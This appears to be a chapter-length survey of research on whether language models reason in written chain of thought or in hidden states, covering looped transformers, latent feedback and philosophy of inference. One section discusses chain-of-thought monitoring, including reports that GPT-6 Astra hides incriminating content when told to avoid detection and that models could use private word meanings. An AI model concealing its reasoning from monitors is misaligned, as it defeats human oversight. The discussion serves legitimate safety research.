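Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, asked whether written steps have to be about the problem. They trained transformers from scratch to find paths through 30×30 mazes. Each path in the training data came after a trace of A*, a standard search algorithm. A* repeatedly explores the square with the lowest total of steps taken so far and estimated distance to the goal, and the trace records each square it considers. A program can therefore check every step, which is impossible for ordinary prose.

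The researchers then trained other networks on the same mazes and paths, but with the traces shuffled, so that each maze came with a trace from a different one. Most of these networks did at least as well:

| Trained on | Tested on | Correct traces | Shuffled traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes without loops | Same type | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| Mazes without loops | Cave-like mazes | 0% | 11.7% |
| Mazes with random walls | Same type | 56.2% | 89.1% |
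| Mazes with random walls | Cave-like mazes | 62.1% | 95.4% |

A network trained on loop-free mazes without traces solved only 10% of new mazes of that type. So training on traces helped a great deal, although the networks trained on shuffled traces never produced a valid trace. Even networks trained on correct traces sometimes gave a correct path after an invalid trace. Reinforcement learning made this more common in the network trained on mazes with random walls. Its accuracy on mazes of that type rose from 56% to 89%, while the share of valid traces fell from 81% to 43%.

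*Position* (2025), from the same group, argues against treating intermediate tokens as thinking, and suggests that a consistent pattern in the training data may matter more than its meaning. In one experiment, shuffling some of the traces made the networks less accurate, while shuffling all of them brought accuracy back to at least its original level. This result fits the suggestion about consistency, but we would also expect it if networks trained on correct traces do use them, because a trace that is only sometimes relevant would mislead such a network.

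The experiment therefore shows that irrelevant text can help, possibly by providing extra positions for computation as dots do, but not that relevant text is unused. The networks were also small and learned a single puzzle. Valmeekam and colleagues found broadly similar results when they retrained an existing language model with eight billion weights, but they too trained it on mazes. Human writing contains many examples of text in which one step follows from another, and a model that has learned from it may use its own text in a similar way.

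### Problems that do not fit in one pass

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argue that a standard transformer must write out some of its reasoning on hard problems, because it has no other way to carry out enough dependent steps. They distinguish this necessity from a propensity to write out reasoning, which a model may have even when it doesn't need to.

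Both the theory of serial depth and some experiments support the argument from necessity. When Lanham and colleagues gave models sums of two to 16 numbers, the written reasoning changed the answer more often on harder sums. On seven of their eight standard tests, it also changed the answers of a 13-billion-weight model more often than those of a 175-billion-weight model. In both comparisons, models relied on the text more when they were less able to answer without it. Brauer and colleagues cite a later study by Emmons and colleagues, who found that when a task requires written reasoning, models struggle to evade monitoring of that reasoning unless they get significant help.

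Whether a task requires written reasoning also helps explain the results with hints. A model needs little reasoning to adopt a suggested answer, so it can use the hint without writing about it. How often a model acknowledges such hints is therefore weak evidence about whether it relies on the written steps of a long calculation.

The argument does not guarantee that people can understand the text. A model could in principle use ordinary words with a private meaning, although Korbak and colleagues think that learning from human writing makes this unlikely by default. The argument also does not guarantee that the text contains every consideration. A model might have to write out a long calculation but decide what to calculate without writing down why. The more a model can work out in its hidden states, the fewer problems it needs text to solve.

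### Less to read in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model's chain of thought is less useful for monitoring than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in it and is less likely to include incriminating information. These findings come mostly from tests in which OpenAI told the model to avoid detection. OpenAI has seen no evidence of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text, and it infers that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that require less reasoning. This inference relies on the argument from necessity.

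The machine-learning author Raschka offers a more ordinary explanation, that more capable models need fewer written steps, just as a well-prepared student needs less scrap paper in an exam. Astra uses fewer tokens than Sol to reach the same accuracy, perhaps because it makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna uses 80% more tokens than Sol at similar performance, but Raschka doubts that anyone is very worried about Sol being harder to interpret than Luna. He says OpenAI's system card for Astra associates the decline mostly with shorter, less informative reasoning chains.

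Raschka's explanation covers two different changes. If Astra makes fewer false starts, its shorter text may still contain every step that matters. But if it now carries out in its hidden states some steps that Sol had to write down, the text no longer shows those steps. Counting tokens cannot distinguish the two. Being better at solving problems also does not by itself explain why Astra has more control over what it writes. Pachocki says that chain-of-thought monitoring is getting harder for reasons that do not depend on changes in architecture, although press reports had linked Astra's reasoning to a looped design.

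### How to test a single step

A good test of a written step predicts a particular wrong answer in advance. Suppose a model has written "17 × 20 = 340" and "17 × 4 = 68" on the way to 408. A researcher changes 340 to 350 and makes the model answer. If it adds the two written numbers, it should now answer 418. The effect of the step is then

share of runs that give 418 after the change − share that give 418 without it

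If the shares are 80% and 1%, the effect is 0.79. This is better evidence than a fall in accuracy, because any damage to the text might lower accuracy. As a control, writing "three hundred and forty" instead of 340 should leave the answer at 408.

The model might also correct the error and still answer 408, even though it had read the altered step. To avoid this, *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) corrupts a step and removes everything after it. It also examines how the model's hidden states change, which helps distinguish a real breakdown in the reasoning from a superficial change in the output.

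Even an answer of 418 does not prove that the model needed the written step to reach 408. It might have computed 408 before writing anything, then followed the altered text. The researcher should therefore also delete the step and see how often the model still reaches 408.

Copying hidden states, as Brauer and colleagues did with dots, would provide a further check. A researcher could leave "340" in the text but replace the model's hidden states at that step with those from "18 × 20 = 360" in a similar problem. If the final addition uses those states, the answer should move towards 360 + 68 = 428.

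The same method can test whether a stated reason affected the answer. Suppose a model estimates that the drive to the landing takes forty minutes, concludes that the driver will miss the last ferry, and recommends the northern bridge. If the estimate led to the recommendation, changing "forty" to "twenty" should make the model recommend the ferry, while changing the ferry's colour should make no difference.

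## Can a language model reason without writing its steps down?

A language model can do some of its reasoning in hidden states, and extra passes through the same layers let it do more. The gains are clearest on problems that require combining several given facts, such as school mathematics. But models that make extra passes still write long chains of thought for hard problems, and most run the same number of passes for every question.

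Ordinary models already take a few unwritten steps. Within one forward pass, Claude can work out that the animal that spins webs is a spider and then that it has eight legs. The number of layers limits how many steps a model can take this way. To allow more steps, designers either run some layers several times for each token, or pass the final hidden state to the next position, where all the layers can process it again.

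### Running the same layers again

Two research models from 2025, Huginn and Ouro, have become the standard examples of repeated layers:

- Huginn: text → 2 layers → the same 4 layers, many times → 2 layers → next token
- Ouro: text → the same 48 layers, four times → next token

Huginn has 3.5 billion weights and learned from 800 billion tokens. Its first two layers turn the text into a set of vectors, e. Each loop then receives both e and the result of the loop before:

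zₜ₊₁ = R(zₜ, e)

where z is the hidden state, which starts as random noise, and R stands for the four shared layers. Geiping and colleagues, who built Huginn, chose the number of loops at random during training, much as Bansal and colleagues did with their maze networks. The model therefore learned to work at many different depths, and a user can choose 8, 32 or 64 loops. With 32 loops, each token goes through 132 layers, although the model stores only eight.

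Ouro, from ByteDance, has no separate opening and closing layers and receives the input only once. The version with 2.6 billion weights sends each token through 192 layers. An exit gate assigns each pass a probability of stopping, and the model uses the output of the first pass at which the cumulative probability crosses a threshold. However, Raschka found that the released code seems to compute all four passes before selecting one, in which case the gate would save no computation.

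A looped model that runs 22 layers twice has half as many layer weights as a model with 44 separate layers, but it does about as much computation. Looping also doesn't reduce the memory that attention needs, because every layer stores vectors for use in processing later tokens, and the second pass produces a second set of them.

### Passing a hidden state to the next position

The other approach changes what one forward pass hands to the next:

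- Ordinary model: final hidden state → chosen token → next pass
- Coconut: final hidden state → next pass
- Full-bandwidth transformer: final hidden state and chosen token → next pass

Coconut, a method Hao and colleagues introduced in 2024, lets a language model do part of its reasoning without writing by feeding its final hidden state directly back in as the next input. They first trained a small model on written reasoning, then replaced the written steps with hidden states a few at a time. To multiply 17 × 24, such a model might pass on a vector instead of writing "17 × 20 = 340".

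Unlike a token, which commits the model to one continuation, a vector can blend several. For the driver at the flooded bridge, it could contain a strong pattern for the northern bridge and a weaker one for the ferry. Hao and colleagues claim that Coconut uses such blends to explore several branches of a search at once. Their evidence comes from a logic task in which the model follows links between invented categories. When they made the model return to text after one or two hidden steps, it gave substantial probability to several possible next steps.

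This is weak evidence of a search because, like the two rhymes in Claude's couplet, it shows only that several options were available. To test whether the model follows each branch, researchers could remove one branch from the vector and check whether only the later steps that depend on it disappear.

Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, keep the written token and add the hidden state to it. If h is the final hidden state at the last position and e is the vector for the token just written, the next input is

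input = (A × h) · gate(B × e)

where A and B are learned tables of weights. The gate produces a number between 0 and 1 for every entry, and each entry of A × h is multiplied by its own number. The written token thus controls how much of each part of the hidden state gets through. The lower layers can therefore use what the top layer worked out at the previous position, even if the model did not write it down.

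Feedback makes training harder because the network can't process a position until it has finished the one before, whereas an ordinary transformer processes every position of a training text at once. Wang, Cai and colleagues get around this by running the whole text through the network, moving all the final hidden states one place to the right, and running the text again with those states as part of the input. Most of the training uses a single pass. When the rest used only two passes, the feedback became unstable once it ran for longer than in training. Running a third pass on 3% of the batches fixed this, and the prediction error then stayed flat through 30 rounds of feedback.

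A model with a billion weights trained in this way matched or approached ordinary transformers trained on about 1.5 times as many tokens. The feedback adds less than 1% to the computation per token when the model is writing. The model also wrote shorter reasoning on a set of competition mathematics problems without losing accuracy, which we would expect if it now kept some intermediate results in the hidden state. But Raschka points out that this effect disappeared after instruction tuning, which further trains a model to follow requests.

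Feedback widens the connection between one run of the stack and the next, but Wang, Cai and colleagues stress that it does not lengthen the chain of dependent steps, since a model that writes 1,000 tokens already runs its stack 1,000 times in sequence. It also creates a path from the first token to the last that never goes through readable text, so by the measure of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, opaque serial depth now grows with the length of the answer. *Attention Latent Feedback* (2026) widens the connection further by also passing on outputs from inside the stack.

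### More help with mathematics than with facts

Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Looped Models Done Right*, compared the designs of Huginn and Ouro under equal conditions. They trained models from scratch that all stored 28 layers. One ran them once, and the looped ones used them for a total of 112 layer runs. For comparison, they also trained a model with 112 separate layers and about four times as many weights:

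| Percentage correct | Trivia questions | School mathematics | Competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 layers, run once | 25.2 | 29.1 | 12.8 |
| Ouro's design | 28.5 | 55.0 | 20.8 |
| Huginn's design | 29.0 | 60.7 | 27.4 |
| 112 separate layers | 38.8 | 64.2 | 47.6 |

On school mathematics, Huginn's design closes 90% of the gap between the small model and the large one, but on trivia it closes only 28%. This makes sense if a model stores facts in its weights, because running a layer again adds no weights. Raschka describes a 2025 experiment that tested memory directly. With the number of weights fixed, looping barely changed how much information the model memorised, but it improved performance on multi-step mathematics problems.

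The division is only approximate. In competition mathematics, looping closes only 42% of the gap, perhaps because such problems also require knowing methods. Some tasks also need few loops. In Huginn's own tests, accuracy at choosing how a text continues levelled off after about eight loops, while accuracy in mathematics and programming kept improving.

Huang and colleagues also tested the parts of Huginn's design separately. Confining the loop to the middle of the network, between ordinary layers, helped mathematics most and raised the competition score by 12 points. Supplying the input again at every loop improved programming and questions with worked examples by four to seven points, but lowered both mathematics scores by about three points. Huang and colleagues suggest that the repeated input may pull the hidden state back towards the question when a calculation needs to move away from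 it. This is consistent with Wang and Reid's finding that Huginn keeps recomputing its answer, with a memory of only about two repetitions.

Huang and colleagues also tried giving the loop two states, one fast and one slow, as in the Hierarchical Reasoning Model. Three scores rose by more than a point and three fell by more than a point, including competition mathematics, which fell by seven. The two states shared layers, so the test does not rule out a benefit from separate ones, but it is another sign that the hierarchy itself adds little. They trained each design only once, so differences of a point or two could be chance.

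### What happens in each loop

If the loops formed a hidden chain of thought, we might expect 340 to appear in one loop, 68 in another and 408 in a third. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu and colleagues (2025) looked for a pattern like this in Huginn by tracking how highly the model ranked the intermediate and final results of arithmetic problems from loop to loop. They found little evidence of separate stages. Wang and Reid found more evidence of an intermediate step in Ouro, where "Italy" grew stronger with every loop as the model worked towards the answer, the Italian lira. But Ouro rebuilds its concepts in each loop, which looks more like revising a draft than adding the next step of an argument.

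However, the loops do not all do the same thing. Huang and colleagues built looped versions of mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. Their Huginn-style model used different experts in different loops. When they forced the later loops to reuse the experts from the first, accuracy fell on all six tasks they tried. The model's accuracy therefore depends on processing a token differently across loops, but the experiment does not show what each loop contributes.

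In *LoopCoder-v2*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how far and in what direction each loop moves the hidden state. In their programming models, the second loop made most of the useful changes. Later loops made smaller changes that partly reversed one another, and the vectors for different tokens became more alike. A person working through an argument can make as much progress in the tenth step as in the second, but additional loops soon stop helping these models.

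None of these methods would detect every form of hidden reasoning. For example, an intermediate result might not correspond to any word. But the studies so far fit gradual refinement better than a sequence of distinct steps.

### What a loop is worth

A second pass costs about as much computation as a new set of layers, so a designer has to ask which is the better purchase. Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, trained 116 models to find out. All the models they compared ran 20 layers per token, but the looped ones reached this number by repeating a smaller block two, four or eight times. The prediction errors fitted a formula in which a model's effective size is

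weights used once + r⁰·⁴⁶ × weights in the loop

where r is the number of loops. An exponent of 1 would make a repeated layer as good as a new one, and an exponent of 0 would make repetition useless.

With four loops, the model has four layers that it uses once and four that it uses four times. Since 4⁰·⁴⁶ is about 1.9, this is worth 4 + 1.9 × 4 = 11.6 separate layers. The model stores only eight, so looping increases its capacity, but it uses as much computation as 20 layers. In Schwethelm and colleagues' example, a looped model with 410 million weights predicts text as well as an ordinary one with 580 million, but takes as much computation to train as one with a billion. When they repeated the comparison with about 20 times the computation of their largest regular runs, the looped model was behind by a similar margin.

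The exponent depends on how the model is built and trained. Adjusting the weights using only the last few loops, a common shortcut, lowered it to 0.38. This fits Jolicoeur-Martineau's experience with Sudoku, where training through all the updates made a large difference. Giving the model several parallel channels from one loop to the next raised the exponent to 0.65.

*SMELT* (2026) appears to contradict this result. It reports that looped mixture-of-experts models with up to 54 billion weights needed 6.8% to 18% less training computation than unlooped ones to reach the same prediction error. The advantage was largest in programming and grew with the length of the text and the number of examples in the prompt.

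The difference is probably due mainly to what each study held equal. In Schwethelm and colleagues' study, models with more loops stored fewer weights. The SMELT models gain depth by running the middle half of their layers twice, and they use smaller vectors to offset the extra computation. They then add experts until they store as many weights as the unlooped model. This adds little computation because each token uses only a few experts.

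Other comparisons support this explanation. *Gated Recurrent Transformers* (Hegazy, Alanwar and Elhoushi, 2026) added a learned gate to a looped model to control how much of the hidden state each loop replaces. With equal computation and just over a third of the weights, the model matched an ordinary transformer at the smallest size tested but fell slightly behind at two larger sizes. At the middle size, it overtook the ordinary model when both had twice as much training data. Huang and colleagues' looped mixture-of-experts model stored a quarter as many weights as the unlooped model they compared it with. It scored eight points lower on trivia, the same on competition mathematics and three points higher on school mathematics.

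| Study | Stored weights in the looped model | Result with equal computation per token |
|---|---|---|
| Schwethelm and colleagues | 31% to 61% of the unlooped model's | Unlooped models predict text better |
| Hegazy and colleagues | 36% to 37% | Equal at small size, slightly worse at larger sizes |
| Huang and colleagues (experts) | 25% | Unlooped model leads on seven of ten tests |
| *SMELT* | 100% | Looped models need 6.8% to 18% less training |

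Looping is therefore worthwhile if memory is scarce, or if a designer can restore the lost weights with few extra resources. But using it in place of a larger model involves tradeoffs.

### Looping a finished model

Developers disagree about whether to convert a trained model into a looped one or train a looped model from the start. *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026), from the Chinese recruitment company Boss Zhipin, describes a small model that runs its 22 layers twice. Its developers tried both methods and found that training with the loop from the start worked much better. They suggest that the layers need to adapt to repeated use throughout training.

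The Chinese company Z.ai took the opposite route and made GLM-5.4 by converting its existing model GLM-5. Press reports differ on why. According to iXBT's *Z.ai представила ИИ-модель GLM-5.4* (2026), Z.ai says that looped models trained from scratch did worse than ordinary transformers with the same computation. DonanımHaber's *Yapay zekâda ezber bozan mimari* (2026) reports the stronger claim that conversion gives better results than training a looped model from scratch with the same computation.

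Only the stronger claim contradicts Nanbeige's finding. A looped model trained from scratch could do better than a converted one and still do worse than an ordinary transformer trained with the same amount of compute, as we would expect from Schwethelm and colleagues' results. The companies also had different constraints. Nanbeige's developers wanted the best possible model with three billion weights. Z.ai already had a trained model with 750 billion, and in its own test on a smaller model, conversion noticeably improved performance with about 10% more total training.

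Nanbeige's looped model does better than larger models on many tasks, but this is weak evidence that loops help. It scored seven points higher than its unlooped predecessor in school mathematics and 16 points higher on a broad test of knowledge, even though loops usually help least with knowledge. The developers also gave the model more and better training text, which probably explains much of the improvement.

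Independent attempts at conversion have had poor results. *Improving Test-Time Scaling with Adaptive Looped Transformers* (You, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compares versions of an Alibaba model with 1.7 billion weights that were given either an ordinary final stage of training or the same stage with loops. The ordinary version averaged 37.7% over ten tests. Ouro's design scored 37.3% with two passes and 36.4% with four, although four passes took 3.75 times as much computation per token. Huginn's design reached 38.4% with about the same amount of computation.

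When You and colleagues let the models write for longer, the looped ones improved faster. On competition mathematics, each doubling of computation raised the score by 2.1 points with Ouro's design and by 1.8 points with no loop. But the ordinary model still scored higher at every amount of computation they could compare.

Results for individual tokens help explain why. In the Ouro-style model, the second pass left the prediction error almost unchanged for 52% of tokens and increased it for 22%, so only about a quarter benefited. One pass is probably enough to predict many tokens, such as the end of a common phrase, and another can only make a good prediction worse.

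Converted models from an earlier project also improved little with more loops. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models*, tested a looped version of Meta's Llama on five sets of mathematics problems. Its average score rose from 15.8% with two loops to 19.6% with eight, but on one set it fell from 15% to 13%. They did not test the same model without loops, so these figures cannot show whether conversion helped.

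### Running for too long

The overthinking that Bansal and colleagues found in maze networks also affects looped language models. Yang, Han and colleagues ran the smaller version of Ouro for up to twice its normal four passes. It averaged 64.5% on the mathematics problems with two passes, 67.4% with four and 55.1% with eight.

Repeating a layer can magnify small errors. If each loop multiplies a disturbance in the hidden state by 1.1, the disturbance is almost seven times as large after 20 loops, but with a factor of 0.9, only 12% of it remains. Yang, Han and colleagues therefore added a training penalty that pushes this factor down, and varied the number of loops at random. A tiny network trained this way to add four-digit numbers stayed at 100% accuracy however long it ran.

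With Ouro, the method helped but did not solve the problem:

| Average score in mathematics | 2 passes | 4 passes | 8 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro | 64.5% | 67.4% | 55.1% |
| Ouro after ordinary further training | 65.3% | 70.5% | 53.0% |
| Ouro after training with the penalty | 66.9% | 74.2% | 65.6% |

A stable network can still settle on a wrong answer, as the Hierarchical Reasoning Model did with some Sudokus. Yang, Han and colleagues saw both instability and this failure in their small addition networks. The cause was normalisation, which rescales the vectors inside a transformer. When it rescaled only the input to each layer, the hidden state grew with every loop until the answers collapsed. When it rescaled the whole state, the network stayed stable but often settled into a useless state.

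A looped model can do worse with more passes, even when it was trained to use that many. Yang, Guo and colleagues trained four separate programming models, each with seven billion weights, to use one, two, three or four passes. On a test of fixing problems in real software, the one-pass model scored 43.0%, the two-pass model 64.4% and the three-pass model 27.6%.

This collapse is probably due in large part to a shortcut in their design. To avoid waiting for one pass to finish before starting the next, the model begins each later pass on a token with the hidden state of the token before it. This makes it almost as fast as a model with one pass, but those passes start from a slightly wrong state. The harm from this mismatch stays about the same while the benefit of each further pass shrinks. Huang and colleagues' Huginn-style models, which ran their loops one after another, worked well with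 eight loops.

### GLM-5.4 and GPT-6 Astra

Some large commercial models now use loops. Z.ai's GLM-5.4, released in November 2026, runs 28 layers twice for every token. The company claims that this lets a model with 750 billion weights match models with two to three trillion. iXBT noted at the release that Z.ai had published neither full results nor the weights, so nobody outside the company could check the comparison.

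According to Inc. Russia, Z.ai found the largest gains in mathematics, science and tasks with long texts. On some tests the model also used 10% to 14% fewer tokens for reasoning, which the report attributes to computation moving from the text into the loops. That is possible, but a more accurate model may write less because it makes fewer false starts, as Raschka argued about Astra. Either way, most of the written reasoning remains. Z.ai admits that GLM-5.4 sometimes reasons for too long and keeps rechecking its conclusions.

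It is less clear whether GPT-6 Astra uses loops. About two days before the model's release in September 2026, the technology publication The Information reported that it did. When Raschka wrote about the model the following week, OpenAI had not confirmed this. He thinks the report is probably right, but that Astra's performance comes more from better training methods and data than from loops.

Pachocki responded to the coverage without saying whether Astra has loops. His statement that its depth is "within a factor of two of GPT-4" could be true with or without them. Suppose, for illustration, that GPT-4 has 100 layers. Astra could then send each token through up to 200, either by running 100 layers twice or 50 layers four times, or by having 200 separate layers and no loop.

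Pachocki's statement would rule out running 100 layers 16 times, and it would seem to rule out using Coconut's method over a long answer too. It therefore implies a limit on how much reasoning Astra can do between one written token and the next, whether or not Astra loops.

### Letting the model choose the number of loops

Two fixed passes make a model deeper, but they don't let it control how much it computes for each token. GLM-5.4 runs its 28 layers twice for every token, whether it is copying a telephone number or taking the hardest step of a proof. DonanımHaber reports that a learned mechanism adjusts how much each token's hidden state changes, so the second pass can make a large or small revision. GLM-5.4 can still extend its reasoning only by writing more, like any other reasoning model.

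Other designs vary the number of loops. Huginn, for example, has an optional rule that stops looping when predictions from successive loops are almost the same, so the model spends more loops on tokens whose predictions take longer to settle. Like the convergence check in the puzzle solver FPRM, this rule does not test whether a prediction is right.

Mixture-of-Recursions, a 2025 design that Raschka describes, uses a small learned router instead. In one version, the router reads a token's hidden state at the start and assigns it one, two or three passes. This assignment is an advance estimate of difficulty, a little like the one Sheng and colleagues found at the start of a written chain of thought. In another version, each pass selects the tokens that continue to the next. The smallest models did worse than ordinary transformers, but larger ones caught up and often did better.

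You et al. trained a model, TaH2, to decide after each pass whether to run another. A small network called a decider receives the token, the current hidden state and the most likely next tokens. It outputs a probability that another pass is worthwhile, and the model stops when this falls below 0.5. During training, the system runs one more pass after the decider chooses to stop and checks whether the prediction would have improved. The decider therefore learns from the measured benefit of continuing, whereas Graves's halting unit learned from a fixed penalty per step.

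On the same ten tests and the same 1.7-billion-weight model, adaptive looping turned a null result into a clear gain:

| Design | Passes per token | Computation per token | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No loop | 1 | 1.00 | 37.7% |
| Ouro's design | 4 | 3.75 | 36.4% |
| TaH2 without the decider | 4 | 3.97 | 40.3% |
| TaH2 | up to 4 | 1.47 | 40.9% |
| TaH2 | up to 8 | 2.37 | 42.5% |

Even without the decider, TaH2 beats the ordinary model by 2.6 points, probably because it supplies the token again at each pass, which Ouro's design does not. The decider adds only 0.6 points with a limit of four passes, but it reduces the computation by almost two thirds. This reduction matters when the models are compared at equal total computation. In that comparison, TaH2 scored about 3.4 points above the ordinary model's best result on competition mathematics.

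This is good evidence that a language model can learn to control how long it works on a token. But the decider estimates only whether another pass would improve the next token. While the model writes "17 × 20 = 340", the decider might stop early at every token because each is easy to predict, even though the full multiplication is unfinished. How long the model works on the whole problem still depends on the written text, because it continues until it writes the token that ends its reasoning.

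Z.ai is also studying ways to give harder tasks more loops, according to Inc. Russia, and plans a much larger looped model.

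## Does any of this count as deliberation?

If deliberation depends only on how the steps of a process cause one another, some of these systems deliberate. Stricter accounts also require a reasoner to see its premises as supporting its conclusion, to be responsible for its reasoning, or to follow logic rather than statistical patterns. The disagreement is partly about how to use the word, but some of it leads to different predictions about what a model will do.

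An invented case makes the accounts easier to compare. Someone asks a reasoning model to prove that n² − 1 is divisible by 24 whenever n is odd and not a multiple of 3. The model writes n² − 1 as (n − 1)(n + 1), shows that this product is divisible by 4 and 6, and proposes to conclude that it is divisible by 4 × 6 = 24. Then it tests this step on 12, which is divisible by 4 and 6 but not by 24. It drops the step and uses 8 and 3 instead. Both n − 1 and n + 1 are even and one of them is a multiple of 4, so their product is divisible by 8. The product is also divisible by 3, because n is not a multiple of 3 and so either n − 1 or n + 1 must be. Since 8 and 3 have no common factor, the product is divisible by 24.

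Suppose that researchers then edit the text. The model keeps its original step when they change 12 to 48, which is divisible by 24, and it usually finishes the faulty proof when they delete the test. The test on 12 therefore causes the model to change course.

### When is a chain of causes an inference?

On a functional view, a process is deliberation if its states cause one another in the right pattern, whether neurons, hidden states or written words carry them. The proof shows much of this pattern. The model proposes a provisional step, tests it, gets a result that counts against it and replaces it, and each stage leads to the next.

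Identifying the right pattern is harder. *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference* (Boghossian, 2018) describes a depressed man who thinks of all the suffering in the world whenever he thinks that he is having fun. The thought about fun causes the thought about suffering because of its content, but he has not inferred anything, because his fun is not his reason for believing that people suffer. Similarly, a model trained on text in which "but consider 12" often follows "divisible by 4 and by 6" might produce the second phrase because of the content of the first, without inferring anything.

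Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, in *Inferential Transitions*, distinguish inference from association in two ways. An inference follows a rule that depends on the structure of the thoughts, not their subject matter, so a person who believes "if p then q" and "p" will move to "q" whatever p and q are about. The two also change differently. Someone who learns that bananas are really red will stop inferring that a banana is yellow, but a good argument does not break an association, which fades only after the person repeatedly encounters one thing without the other.

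A thinker can follow a rule without representing it. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum call a rule "built into the architecture" if thoughts of one form lead to a thought of another form unless something interferes, such as a lapse of memory. So a person can follow a rule and still make mistakes.

Researchers could apply this to the proof by replacing 4 and 6 with 6 and 10 and checking whether the model finds a counterexample such as 30, which is divisible by both numbers but not by 60. They could also check that it accepts 8 and 9, which have no common factor greater than 1. If the model passes both tests, the gloomy association is a poor comparison for its reasoning.

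However, the account covers only representations made of parts that can recombine, as words do in a sentence. The model's text has such parts, but researchers disagree about whether its hidden states do. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also say that thinking a problem through involves searching memory, drawing analogies and imagining situations in addition to inference, so a system could draw inferences by their standard and still not deliberate.

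### Taking the premises to support the conclusion

Boghossian thinks that a background rule is not enough for inference. In 2014 he proposed the taking condition, which *Against the Taking Condition* (McHugh and Way, 2016) sets out and criticises. Under this condition, inferring involves a thinker "taking his premises to support his conclusion" and drawing the conclusion because of that. The depressive does not meet the condition, since he does not take his fun to be evidence of suffering.

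McHugh and Way distinguish taking one claim to support another from merely treating it as support. A thinker treats a claim as support by behaving in a way that would be appropriate only if the claim were support, and can do so without representing it as support. In the proof, the model treats the test on 12 as a reason to drop its step. The taking condition also requires a state in the model that represents the test as a reason and helps cause the change.

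The main objection is a regress that Lewis Carroll described in 1895. Consider the end of the proof:

1. The product is divisible by 8 and by 3.
2. If a number is divisible by 8 and by 3, it is divisible by 24.
3. So the product is divisible by 24.

Suppose the reasoner must also accept that lines 1 and 2 support line 3. If this claim is another premise, the reasoner must then accept that all three premises together support line 3. That adds a fourth premise, which requires a fifth, and so on, so the reasoner never reaches line 3.

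Boghossian divides the problem in two. The first part is how a thinker can rationally take premises to support a conclusion without first inferring that they do. He answers that in basic cases the thinker does this by intuition, as the premises simply strike them as supporting the conclusion. The second part is how taking the premises this way leads to the conclusion without a further inference. He compares this to a tennis player who intends to play a backhand if the ball comes to her left and a forehand if it comes to her right. The intention controls her stroke, although she doesn't reason from it during the rally. In quick inferences, where people don't notice taking the premises as support, he thinks that this state guides them tacitly, much as the rules for starting a phone guide an experienced user whose mind is on other things.

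McHugh and Way object that an intuition about support seems to require the concept of support, which young children may lack although they can apparently reason. They also find it unclear how the intuition could lead anyone to the conclusion without being an extra premise. Wright (2012) had already argued for dropping the taking condition, and Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, considers it coherent but unnecessary.

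One argument in its favour starts from the oddness of saying "p, so q, but p does not support q". Hlobil (2014), in *Against Boghossian, Wright and Broome on inference*, proposes that a theory of inference should explain this oddness, and thinks this is a better test of a theory than whether it meets the taking condition. McHugh and Way reply that the speaker is irrational by his own standards, which explains the oddness without assuming that every inference includes a belief about support.

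The tennis example answers the regress, but if a tacit state can control a conclusion without inference, it begins to look like a rule built into the architecture. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum argue that such a rule already plays the main role that taking was meant to play. They reserve "explicit taking" for thinkers who are also disposed to endorse the step by thinking "p, therefore q". The model in the example writes "so this step fails", but this is weak evidence of explicit taking, because the model learned to use "so" from human writing. It would be better evidence if the model withdrew a conclusion whenever it came to deny that the premises supported that conclusion.

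### Responsibility

Boghossian is interested in a kind of inference that makes one belief the basis for another, that people can assess as good or bad, and for which they can hold the thinker responsible. He also excludes "machine inferences" from this kind because we hold at most their designers, builders or users responsible. He draws a comparison with digestion, which can go well or badly even though a person isn't directly responsible for it.

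This is partly a claim about what people do, so evidence from hidden states cannot refute it. It also doesn't imply that the model's proof works differently from a person's. Boghossian accepts that transitions sensitive to content may well account for what people call inference in machines. A natural reply is that the first two features can occur without the third. The model's final proof correctly relies on the fact that 8 and 3 have no common factor, whether or not anyone deserves praise for it.

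Boghossian would not accept this separation. He argues that one belief can become the basis for another only through a mental action, which has a goal and could have been performed differently by the thinker. On his view, whether a trained network can deliberate therefore depends on whether it can act towards a goal, and on whether a process made up of automatic calculations can be an action.

### Automatic parts

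Each token in the proof comes from a fixed calculation. In 2012 the philosophers Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder gave an argument that undermines the claim that nothing made of such steps could be deliberation.

People deliberate voluntarily and for reasons. The driver at the flooded bridge starts comparing routes because her usual one is closed. If doing something for a reason always required deliberating about it first, she would have had to deliberate about whether to compare routes, before that about whether to deliberate about that, and so on without end. Since people do manage to start, there must be involuntary processes that let them think and act for reasons without deliberating first. For example, the ferry occurs to the driver as an option without her choosing to think of it. Arpaly and Schroeder conclude that deliberation is a useful tool that people operate through these involuntary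 processes.

So a process with automatic parts can still count as deliberation, but having them isn't enough, since digestion has them too. In Arpaly and Schroeder's account, the automatic processes in people already respond to reasons, and a critic can deny that a forward pass does. Experiments can provide evidence about this. In the invented case, the model keeps its step when the test supports it and drops it when the test refutes it, as we would expect from a system that responds to reasons.

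Their argument also separates acting for reasons from deliberating. A model that answers in a single pass because of the right consideration might have the fifth mark of deliberation, concluding for reasons, but show no sign of comparison or revision.

### Whose ends does the model serve?

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle describes deliberation as working back from an end to the means. A doctor deliberates about how to heal, not whether to. If several means would work, people look for the easiest and best. If there is only one, they ask how to bring it about, then how to bring about whatever that requires, until they reach something they can do immediately. If they come to something impossible, such as needing money they cannot get, they give up that approach.

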